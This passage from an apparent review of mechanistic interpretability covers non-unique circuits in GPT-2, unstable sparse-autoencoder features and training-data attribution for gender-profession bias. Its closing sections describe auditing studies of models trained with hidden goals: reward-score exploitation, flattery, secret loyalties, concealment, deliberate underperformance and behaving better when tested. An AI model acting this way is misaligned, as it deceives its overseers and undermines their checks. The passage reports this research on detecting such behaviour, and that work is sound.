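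Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for the part of the network that carries it out, as Trinley and colleagues did for pronouns. This approach produced 159 perfect matches in the XOR network. None of the trained networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues argue that preferring small circuits does not show which interpretation is right.

They also discuss whether explanations need to be unique. A developer who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour can use any explanation that makes this possible. But a user who asks how a model gets from "nurse" to "she" presumably expects one answer, and an auditor who receives two incompatible answers has to choose between them.

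### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Networks this small can't show how serious the problem is in a language model. Most studies of it in language models use a task called indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", for example, the model should write "Mary". Researchers traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 by hand, and it has become the standard test for automatic methods.

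In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits for the same task. Their software finds one circuit, then searches again with a penalty for reusing its connections. For IOI, it found a circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits.

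The other tasks gave similar results. The task closest to the nurse sentence tests gender agreement, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after a woman's name. Two circuits for this task had accuracies of 96.0% and 95.3% and overlapped by 6.2%.

Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every IOI circuit. With only these 11, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time, and with only three of them it did so 86.7% of the time. Yet the full model didn't need any one of those three, since its accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when one was deleted. When the researchers split the task by the order of the names, they also found working circuits that used none of the three.

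Some of this variety arises because the test is easy to pass. A circuit only has to give the right name a higher probability than the other name, even if its other predictions differ from the model's. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared this test with a stricter one, in which the circuit has to match the model's probabilities across the whole vocabulary. The lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 6.4% under the easier test and 34% under the stricter one.

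Such a search might also assemble connections that work in isolation but contribute little in the intact model. Chen and colleagues maintain that the alternative circuits are active in normal operation. They regard each circuit as meaningful but argue against calling any one of them "the" mechanism.

### One task, 15,840 combinations of settings

Analysts can also get different circuits unintentionally, by making different reasonable choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the effect of such choices on circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small. The choices included what the search optimises, how to disable the rest of the model, how to score the result and how strict a threshold the circuit must meet. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

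The study covered 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then converted each of these circuits into a short statement of the kind a company might file to describe a system's "general logic" under the EU's AI Act. The statement named the layers that dominated the circuit (early, middle or late) and described its size as sparse, moderate or distributed.

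Mahale calculated how often two combinations of settings led to different statements:

share of differing pairs = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Here n is the number of circuits that led to a particular statement, the sum runs over all the statements, and N is 7,561. The resulting share was 73.2%. With nine different statements, it could not have been much higher than 89%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common, from 28.5%, to late layers. Two competent auditors could therefore give contradictory accounts of the same model doing the same task.

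Much of the disagreement is between circuits of different sizes, as the next table shows.

| Circuits compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All circuits | 73.2% |
| All circuits, naming only the layers | 57.3% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Circuits of the same size, naming only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

Among circuits of the same size, those found by the search methods agreed with each other more often than random ones did, so the methods do find something about the model. A large random circuit touches every part of the model and always yields the same statement. This is the only reason random circuits seemed slightly more consistent than the found ones across all sizes (67.7% of pairs differed).

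Circuit size also helps explain the conflict between early and late layers. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same statement, and the totals imply that it was the most common one, "early layers, distributed". About two thirds of the circuits behind that statement therefore contained nearly a third of the model's 32,491 connections. The second most common statement described sparse circuits, so comparing the two statements mostly means comparing very large circuits with very small ones.

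Many of the small circuits did little better than guessing between the two names, which would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy ranged from about 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. A third of the statements came from circuits with only ten connections. A careful analyst would probably have rejected many of these, so the 73.2% may overstate how often two careful analysts would disagree. But even among circuits with 500, 1,000 or 2,000 connections, 43% to 57% of same-size pairs differed. The disagreement disappeared only at 5,000 connections and above.

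This study has a single author and covers one model and one task. Mahale had planned to replicate it on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026. The figure could be higher or lower for larger models or for the nurse sentence.

### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

People often ask for an explanation because an output looks wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model they are meant to explain. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in fewer than 1% of the paper's IOI prompts, so a circuit could have a high average score and still reproduce almost none of the model's errors.

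The researchers tested the hand-traced circuit and circuits from three automatic methods, setting the rest of the model to its average values. The circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Choosing between the two names at random would have reproduced about half the errors. The circuits explain the model's failures poorly because they gave the right name on most of the prompts it got wrong.

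The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits tend to reproduce them less often than correct answers. A Gemma model answered 38% of the science questions used to build one circuit incorrectly, yet with 1% of the model's connections, that circuit reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Models also often prefer a wrong answer by only a small margin, which a small disturbance can reverse. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers given with similar confidence, some of the gaps in reproduction rates shrank or vanished, but the gap for IOI remained. A circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers (69.4% against 65.6%).

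Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-traced IOI circuit had left out, and added 63 attention-head outputs at particular positions. On new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points.

One of the missing influences was the object being given. The researchers changed the information the added heads supplied, as if the sentence had said "gave a snack to" instead of "gave a bone to". This restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 errors that the added heads had brought back. The object shouldn't affect who receives it, and nothing in the original circuit showed that it did. Similarly, a circuit built from sentences in which a model writes "she" for a nurse could miss whatever makes the model write "he" in an unusual case.

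### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers usually choose between circuits by a faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit's output matches the model's when they replace all the signals outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the circuit with the better score also better reproduces the model's behaviour on new prompts. It compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method. On four language-model tasks, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's behaviour less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

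These mistakes usually mattered little. On average, the circuit that wrongly scored better did about one to two percentage points worse on new prompts. But these results used replacement signals from other prompts, the mildest of the three options tested. In another experiment, the team altered known circuits and replaced the outside signals with zeros. On a task about comparing years, the worse circuit then scored better in 53.4% of pairs, and its performance was 25.5 points lower on average.

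Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit normally receive signals from the parts outside it, so replacing those signals can change how the circuit itself behaves. To test this, the team restored some of the original signals for 100 wrongly ranked pairs of circuits. In 96 of the pairs, the better circuit then scored higher, and it did so again on new prompts.

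This is good evidence about the cause, but it doesn't give analysts a way to choose a circuit. The team tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and already knew which circuit they wanted the score to prefer. Their measure of the better circuit also relies on replaced signals, so it may have some of the same distortion.

### Features that change between training runs

Lindsey and colleagues built their attribution graphs from internal features, so a graph is only as reliable as its features. A sparse autoencoder, which is trained to find features, starts from random numbers. If a "female" feature appears with one set of starting numbers but not another, it may be partly a product of the training run.

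Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. With about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across runs. They recommend treating features as a useful way to divide up hidden states, rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

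Later work is more reassuring. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of closely matching one in another run. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did.

Removing the stable features damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Although individual unstable features differed between runs, together they covered much the same set of directions each time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces some of the instability to a few extremely large values in hidden states, which different runs reproduce with different features.

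Researchers can therefore train several autoencoders and rely mainly on the features that recur. The usual quality scores can't replace this check, because an autoencoder can score well even if few of its features recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of text with ones trained on 500 million tokens. For a Gemma model, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens did about as well on several standard tests as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched the larger run's features. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

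A high interpretability score doesn't show that a model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the parameters of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the randomized models' activations. In many settings, a language model could describe the autoencoders' features about as accurately as features from the trained models.

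However, features in the random models tended to respond to one word or a few, in early and late layers alike, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. A feature that responds only to "nurse" could therefore come from a model that has learned nothing about nurses, but this is much less likely for one that responds to "nurse", "actress" and "mother".

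*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic test, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

On real language models, the researchers kept part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored nearly as well as normal ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and about as well for making targeted changes to the model (0.73 against 0.72). Their other parts still learned from the data, so the result doesn't show that trained features are meaningless. But neither score is enough to establish that the model really uses a "female" feature. It would be stronger evidence if the feature recurred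 across training runs and ordinary changes in its strength altered the pronoun.

### Different circuits, same computation

One reply to these doubts is that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence of this from a copying task. The model has to predict D when a series such as A B C D is followed later by A B C. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies.

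The models seemed to use the same mechanism for rare and common words, even though the circuits found with them differed. Circuits found with rare words were larger and used different connections, but the connections specific to one frequency range also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most ranges were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping hidden states between runs with rare and common words also indicated that the mechanism was shared.

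A finding of no difference is convincing only if the tests could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different parts of the model, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss very small differences, or differences between features inside a component.

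Mahale anticipated this reply and measured whether the circuits in the GPT-2 study got the same prompts right. They agreed on 60.3% of the prompts, but circuits with the same accuracies would agree almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the search method, while Mahale changed the method and included many circuits that were close to guessing. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even those at which the circuits were most accurate. Accurate circuits evidently made their few errors on different prompts, which fits the finding that circuits often fail to reproduce the model's own errors.

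The data therefore support this reply when the same method finds different circuits for different words, but not as a general defence of circuits found with different settings. Anyone who says that two circuits are "the same computation" also needs a standard for deciding that. Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation, and they propose testing whether two models share an interpretation.

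### What interventions can rule out

A second reply is that better interventions can rule out wrong explanations, which is clearly true in some cases. Switching off the "female" feature would distinguish model A from model B, and adding attention heads revealed what the hand-traced IOI circuit had missed.

Stricter tests also expose weak circuits. Many studies test a circuit while keeping every outgoing connection of each part, including connections the search didn't select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping these unselected connections can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

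*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* makes the same point theoretically. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. The paper proves that, under realistic conditions, many different vectors have effects that nobody can distinguish using only the model's inputs and outputs. Further assumptions or checks, such as testing the vectors in several environments, can identify a unique vector.

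Interventions can rule out some explanations but may leave more than one. The 85 XOR circuits all produced perfect outputs, so testing those outputs again could not distinguish between them. The results on context distortion also show that a badly chosen intervention can rule out the better explanation.

### What reporting standards could change

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper found that both explanations were partly right but could not be compared because the methods behind them differed.

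Lan and colleagues want a shared platform where researchers can publish replications, failed attempts and criticism at any time. They want the checks that prove useful to become common guidelines, and the evidence and assumptions behind each claim to be recorded. Their suggested checks include running a method on a random model, trying several kinds of altered prompt and reporting negative cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest also reporting separately how often a circuit reproduces the model's correct answers and how often it reproduces the model's errors. Barez and colleagues propose a unified framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms.

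Mahale proposes a rule that a regulator could apply without deciding which settings are right. The company would list all the defensible settings, run the analysis with each and file a statement only if a large enough share of the results agreed. Mahale considered thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%, and none of the statements in the GPT-2 study reached any of them. The most common statement accounted for 41.1% of the results, or 72.9% in the simplest version, which had only two possible statements.

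Standardising one setting would help only a little. The choice of measure for scoring circuits has the most influence, but 59.4% of pairs would still differ if every analyst used the same measure. Using the same random selection of prompts would make almost no difference.

If every analyst had to use identical settings, their statements would agree but could all be wrong in the same way. The data better support requiring analysts to report how much their results vary. This would not reduce disagreement, but an auditor could see whether a claim about early layers held under nearly all reasonable settings or fewer than half. Nobody has yet shown that such rules would improve the explanations companies file.

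## Where in training did the link come from?

Suppose every reasonable analysis of a model found the same circuit from "nurse" to "she". The circuit would show how the finished model chooses the pronoun, but not why training produced it rather than a circuit that treats nurses and plumbers alike. Many people who ask why a model links nurses with women probably want to know how training produced the link. One type of question in the IBM interviews was why a system used a given feature at all.

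The link probably comes partly from training texts that mention nurses and women together. This doesn't explain how such texts change a model's parameters, and word counts can mislead, as Gadhia and colleagues found with OLMo 3.

### What a model learns first

At the start of training, a model gives every word about the same probability. Each training step then adjusts the parameters to make the words that came next in the training text more likely. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for the parameters in the early steps and showed that three statistics of the training text are enough to approximate those parameters. The examples in the table come from a collection of simple children's stories.

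| Statistic | Two words score highly if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | the second often comes directly after the first | "red" and "truck" |
| Interchangeability | the same words tend to come before both | "they" and "she" |
| Context | the first often appears anywhere earlier in a text than the second | "pond" and "fish" |

The bigram score for word i followed by word j is

B(i, j) = P(i) × P(j after i) − P(i) / V

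P(i) is the share of all words in the text that are word i, P(j after i) is the share of i's appearances that are followed by j, and V is the number of words in the vocabulary. The last term subtracts what j would score if every word followed i equally often.

Suppose a training text of 10,000 words, with a vocabulary of 1,000, contains "nurse" 20 times. P(nurse) is then 0.002.

| Next word | Times after "nurse" | Calculation | Bigram score |
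|---|---|---|---|
| said | 5 | 0.002 × 0.25 − 0.000002 | 0.000498 |
| she | 1 | 0.002 × 0.05 − 0.000002 | 0.000098 |
| he | 0 | 0.002 × 0 − 0.000002 | −0.000002 |

These scores can't explain the pronoun after "The nurse said that". The model predicts the pronoun at "that", and the bigram scores for "that" are the same whatever the occupation. If "he" follows "that" more often than "she" does in the training text, "he" scores higher even when the sentence is about a nurse.

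The link to "nurse" has to come from the context statistic. Each time "she" appears in the training text, all the words before it share one point equally. In "The nurse said that she", "nurse" gets a quarter of a point. If "she" came after 100 words and only one of them was "nurse", "nurse" would get a hundredth. Over the whole text, "nurse" has a stronger link to "she" than to "he" if it gets more points from appearances of "she" than from appearances of "he". Its score depends on how often it comes before the pronoun and how many other words share the point, but not on how far it is from the pronoun.

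In the simplest version of the model, an attention head that attends to "nurse" raises the scores of words that tend to come later in texts about nurses, and of words interchangeable with those. "She" and "he" tend to follow the same words, so in this version some of the evidence for "she" also counts towards "he".

The model learns these statistics in a fixed order. If all its parameters start at zero, the first step changes only the output weights, the parameters that turn hidden states into word scores. After s steps of size η, they are approximately

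output weights ≈ s × η × B

The parameters that determine what an attention head passes on start to change in the second step, because changing them can't improve the prediction until the output weights contain something. The parameters that determine where the head attends start to change in the third step.

To test the formulas, the researchers trained a three-layer model on the children's stories and compared its parameters with the predicted ones. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers are in exact proportion. With a small step size, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data, or about 3,200 steps, although with these settings the proof guarantees a close match for only about five. With steps ten times as large, it was still above 0.7 after 100 passes.

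The researchers then removed the predicted part from one group of parameters at a time in the second of these models. Removing it from the output weights raised the average prediction error from 5.35 to 8.29, above the 8.00 the model started with. Removing it from the weights that control what the heads pass on, in any one layer, raised the error to between 6.2 and 6.5. Removing it from the weights that control where the heads attend made almost no difference, so a model at this stage could link "nurse" with "she" while attending about equally to every earlier word.

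The proof covers a transformer without feed-forward networks that starts from very small parameters. Im and colleagues also compared their predictions with the relationships between words in the parameters and hidden states of Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model. Early in training, these relationships closely matched the predictions in almost every layer. Later they diverged, starting with the earlier layers. The three statistics are therefore a good account of how a link between "nurse" and "she" could begin, but a less complete account of what a fully trained model has learned.

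### Estimating the effect of one text

Training-data attribution tries to find the training texts responsible for a finished model's behaviour. The most direct method is to remove one text, train the model again and see whether "she" has become less likely. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for 50 texts with a small version of GPT-2, repeating every comparison with 50 random starts, which took 2,550 training runs. Nobody could do this for every text a large model is trained on.

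Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. Barez and colleagues derive the score by giving one text slightly more weight in training and calculating how the parameters would respond:

influence = −(slope of the behaviour) × H⁻¹ × (slope of the text's error)

The behaviour could be the gap between the scores for "she" and "he". The slope of this gap shows how it changes with each parameter. The slope of the error on the training text shows which way training on that text moves the parameters. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the error over all the training texts rises when the parameters change, and so how firmly those texts hold the parameters in place.

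For example, a model might have a single parameter. Raising it widens the gap at a rate of 1 and lowers the error on one training text at a rate of 2, and H is 4. The text's influence on the gap is then −1 × ¼ × (−2) = 0.5. If there are 1,000 training texts, removing this one changes its weight by −1/1000, so the gap should shrink by about 0.0005.

In a real model, H has a row and a column for every parameter, so software approximates it one layer at a time, using two smaller tables per layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this means storing 2 million numbers instead of a trillion.

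The derivation also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters would lower the error, which is rarely true of a neural network. A newer version drops this assumption and slightly changes what is being estimated, to how the parameters would respond to the extra weight if they and the model's predictions had to stay close to their present values. Bae and colleagues report that influence scores estimate this response well. However, this response differs from the effect of never having trained on the text.

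*Under the Influence* (2026) adds that influence functions are sensitive to random variation between training runs and tend to miss the effects of groups of texts. If thousands of texts use "she" for a nurse, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a tiny score even though together they produced the nurse link.

Researchers can test groups of training text by removing them and retraining, at least with small models. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, researchers trained 270 models of 67 million parameters with different groups removed. They caution that even with this check, their influence scores don't predict how large the effect of retraining will be. Word scores had the same limitation, and their rankings were more useful than their exact values.

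The datamodels method resembles LIME, but it removes training texts instead of input words. Researchers train many models on random parts of the training data, then fit a weighted sum that predicts a model's output based on which texts it was trained on. The weights come from real training runs, so obtaining them takes a lot of computation.

### Searching for matching text

Searching the training data for the model's own words takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this across trillions of tokens. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. For each word of the output, the tool finds the longest passage starting there that also appears in the training data, then discards matches contained in longer ones.

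For a short biography of Celine Dion, the tool found matches for phrases about her birthplace and her 1988 Eurovision win. Such matches can help identify what a model may have memorised. But a match shows only that the passage was in the training data, and the model might have written the same words without it. A search for "The nurse said that she" would probably find many passages, and a search for "The nurse said that he" might too. Neither result would show what made one pronoun more likely than the other in the model's output.

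A training text can also affect an output without sharing any of its wording. Barez and colleagues describe a model translating a passage about playing frisbee with a dog from English into Chinese. Influence functions identified a text about a pop star's career, in English with a Chinese translation. The subject was irrelevant, but the text may have helped the model learn to translate.

Even when a model copies something closely, small changes can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at finding the source of code longer than 15 tokens after its variables were renamed. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that appear in many documents. Similarly, an exact search for the nurse sentence would miss "The nurse took off her coat", even though a model could learn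 the same link from it.

### From training texts to internal parts

Influence functions usually estimate how a training text affects a model's output. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used them to estimate how a training text affects one attention head. It replaced the output in the formula with a measure of how well the head performs its function, and considered only the head's own parameters.

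They focused on induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. To check the scores, they retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, over the period when these heads form. Leaving out the highest-scoring texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating those texts made the heads form sooner, while leaving out or repeating random texts had little effect.

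Many of the most influential texts were repetitive computer code or mathematical markup, and some were meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Someone looking for the origin of a useful skill would be unlikely to pick these out by reading the training data.

However, the texts mainly affected how soon the heads appeared. The heads eventually reached a similar strength with or without them, and kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the texts in part of this period. If the nurse link forms in the same way, deleting the most influential texts might only delay it.

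The method also ignores a text's indirect effects through other parts of the model. A head that carries gender from "nurse" to "that" depends on earlier layers to produce the gender information. Texts that taught those layers to produce it could get little or no credit for the head. Chen and colleagues applied the method to OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters, but they did not check the results by retraining the models, which would have cost too much.

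For many behaviours, nobody has identified a head or circuit to use as the target. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied one such behaviour, a three-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal of harmful requests. They fitted a weighted sum of 75 internal features to predict how likely the model was to refuse. For each of 200 training examples, they estimated how one training step would change the weights in that sum.

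Some examples had their largest effect on features they weren't meant to change. Training without these examples improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over using all 200. But the weighted sum described the model poorly. It predicted refusals correctly 64% to 70% of the time, in one test only 1.6 points better than always giving the more common answer. The retraining result suggests that the method can find unhelpful examples, but it is weaker evidence that the features explain why they were unhelpful.

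### Retraining on altered text

The strongest test of a claim about training data is to change the data and train again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, did this for links between gender and professions. They took partly trained OLMo 2 models with one billion and seven billion parameters, altered the next batch of training text and continued training, keeping everything else the same, including the order of the texts.

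They measured bias with sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to decide whom "she" refers to. A biased model is more accurate when the correct answer fits the stereotype than when it doesn't, and they used this difference in accuracy as the measure.

If a model associated a profession with women, the researchers changed every female pronoun to a male one in the documents that mentioned that profession. For professions the model associated with men, they did the reverse. These edits affected between 4.5% and 12.1% of the documents, but only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens.

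Bias fell in both models and for both groups of professions. It fell more in the smaller model, which started out more biased. Training runs on identical data gave slightly different results, so the researchers ran each version three times and compared the averages.

This is better evidence of cause than a word count or an influence score, because the researchers changed the pronouns and the bias changed with them. But the test used only 18 to 91 sentence pairs, depending on the model and the direction of the bias. It also measured how the models interpret a pronoun, not which one they write after "The nurse said that".

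The experiment also can't show whether the model learned from descriptions of nurses as women or from women merely appearing in the same texts, a possibility the context statistic would allow. The researchers swapped all the relevant pronouns in a document, whoever they referred to. In a story about a nurse and her mother, the mother's pronouns would change too.

A second experiment suggests that such co-occurrence is only part of the explanation, at least for facts. The researchers selected facts that a model had just learned, such as the capital of a country, and replaced the documents in the latest batch that mentioned both the country and the city. After retraining, the models knew fewer of these facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if they had always given the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name removed this advantage,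 but those documents made up 17% to 44% of the batch. The knowledge that remained after the first replacement may have come from earlier batches or from texts that connect the two names indirectly.

Matching documents can still matter a lot as a group. For a set of science questions, the researchers replaced the 1,000 documents that best matched each question's keywords. The smaller model's accuracy on questions it had just learned fell from 89.8% to 48.3%. Always choosing the most common answer would score 25%.

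In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), researchers had already weakened BERT's links between gender and professions by training it on Wikipedia sentences with the gendered words swapped. When they left out the original sentences, the links weakened further but sometimes reversed. A developer who changed every nurse in the training data to a man could likewise produce a model that assumes nurses are men.

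Retraining requires the original data in its original order and copies of the model saved during training, so outsiders can do it only with fully open models such as OLMo. It also takes a lot of compute. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated 500 training steps for each test of the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, all early in training. Links that form early may strengthen, weaken or change their internal form later in training, and the experiment did not cover that period.

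The researchers measured the models' answers, not their hidden states. The altered text may have weakened a "female" feature at "nurse", the attention heads that pass it on, or something else. Tracing the circuit in both versions of the model would be one way to find out.

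## When is a mechanistic answer worth its cost?

Tracing a circuit can take a team months. Someone who only wants to know whether a model treats male and female nurses alike can often find out by comparing its outputs on prompts about each. Researchers disagree about how often such tests are enough.

### Understanding the whole system

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety requires an account of how the parts of a system work together. Nobody can test every input a system will meet, but someone who knows how it works may be able to predict what it will do with untested inputs.

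Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. An attribution method could highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the mistake and predicts similar ones. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport used a weapons scanner with the same weakness.

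They also describe how a research team worked out how an image classifier, InceptionV1, detects curves. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but the team could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. Early layers detect short lines, and later layers combine them into curves. One member then built a curve detector by hand from this description, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is a demanding test, because a detector built from a wrong description would probably have behaved differently.

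Neither example explains a whole system. The CLIP finding concerns one kind of neuron, and the InceptionV1 study covered only the first five layers. A tester who thought of sticking labels on fruit would have found CLIP's weakness without looking inside the model. The neurons are useful mainly because they suggest a test that people might not think of.

Kästner and Crook accept that this research takes a lot of time, money and skill, and that it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They hope that automation will reduce these demands and that findings about one model will apply to others.

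### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can produce a useful mechanistic account of a leading model. The model's parameters take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. Any short account must leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to omit the unusual cases in which safety problems often arise. They point out that meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule.

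Kästner and Crook reply that nobody has to explain every parameter, because researchers look for patterns that can involve thousands of parameters and recur across a model. The curve circuit supports this reply for a single behaviour. The reply is weaker for unusual cases, because covering them may require a larger account. The hand-traced GPT-2 circuit for choosing names missed most of the model's errors until researchers added more parts.

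Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, calling the returns so far "roughly nonexistent". Researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of neurons involved in one task, but these did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and Google DeepMind gave research on them lower priority in March 2025.

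They prefer representation engineering, which finds and changes directions in hidden states without tracing circuits. Kästner and Crook count the same method as mechanistic interpretability, so part of the dispute is about what that term covers. The rest is mostly about whether to spend money on tracing circuits.

Barez and colleagues say that the link between understanding models and making them safer is largely untested. They also caution against relying on behaviour alone, because two models can pass the same test by different methods, one of which fails on new inputs, and a model may detect a test and behave better during it. Some researchers want a complete causal account of a model, while others accept partial understanding if it gives them tools for particular safety tasks. Auditing games can measure whether such tools help.

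### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and others try to find it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model that secretly aimed to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered this. Four teams are too few to show which tools helped teams succeed, and a team that knows the answer can't be tested on the same model again.

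In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game many times. They could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability and the training-data search were both key to winning. In one run, an agent used an interpretability tool to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed that it did. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not hold elsewhere.

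AuditBench is a broader test, and its results are less favourable to internal tools. It includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and was trained not to disclose it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model through chat and usually one extra tool, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

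With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool had another language model write varied openings for the target to continue, and raised success to 58.0%. The next two best tools also used only the target's inputs and outputs, and reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Tools that examined the target's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the target had learned its behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. With the stronger kind, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

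The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 1 of 16 with chat alone, but in 15 of 16 with each of two input-output tools. In another case, the autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, a topic closely related to the hidden flaw, but the agent still asked general questions and missed the flaw. A more capable agent might have made better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a game in which input-output access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

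### Ten decisions and a hidden rule

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to follow known rules, so they could check exactly what each tool revealed. The models made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using one to four of ten listed facts. Some also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. A language model then saw ten of a small model's decisions, usually with one tool's output, and tried to predict the others.

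| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching, a related method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
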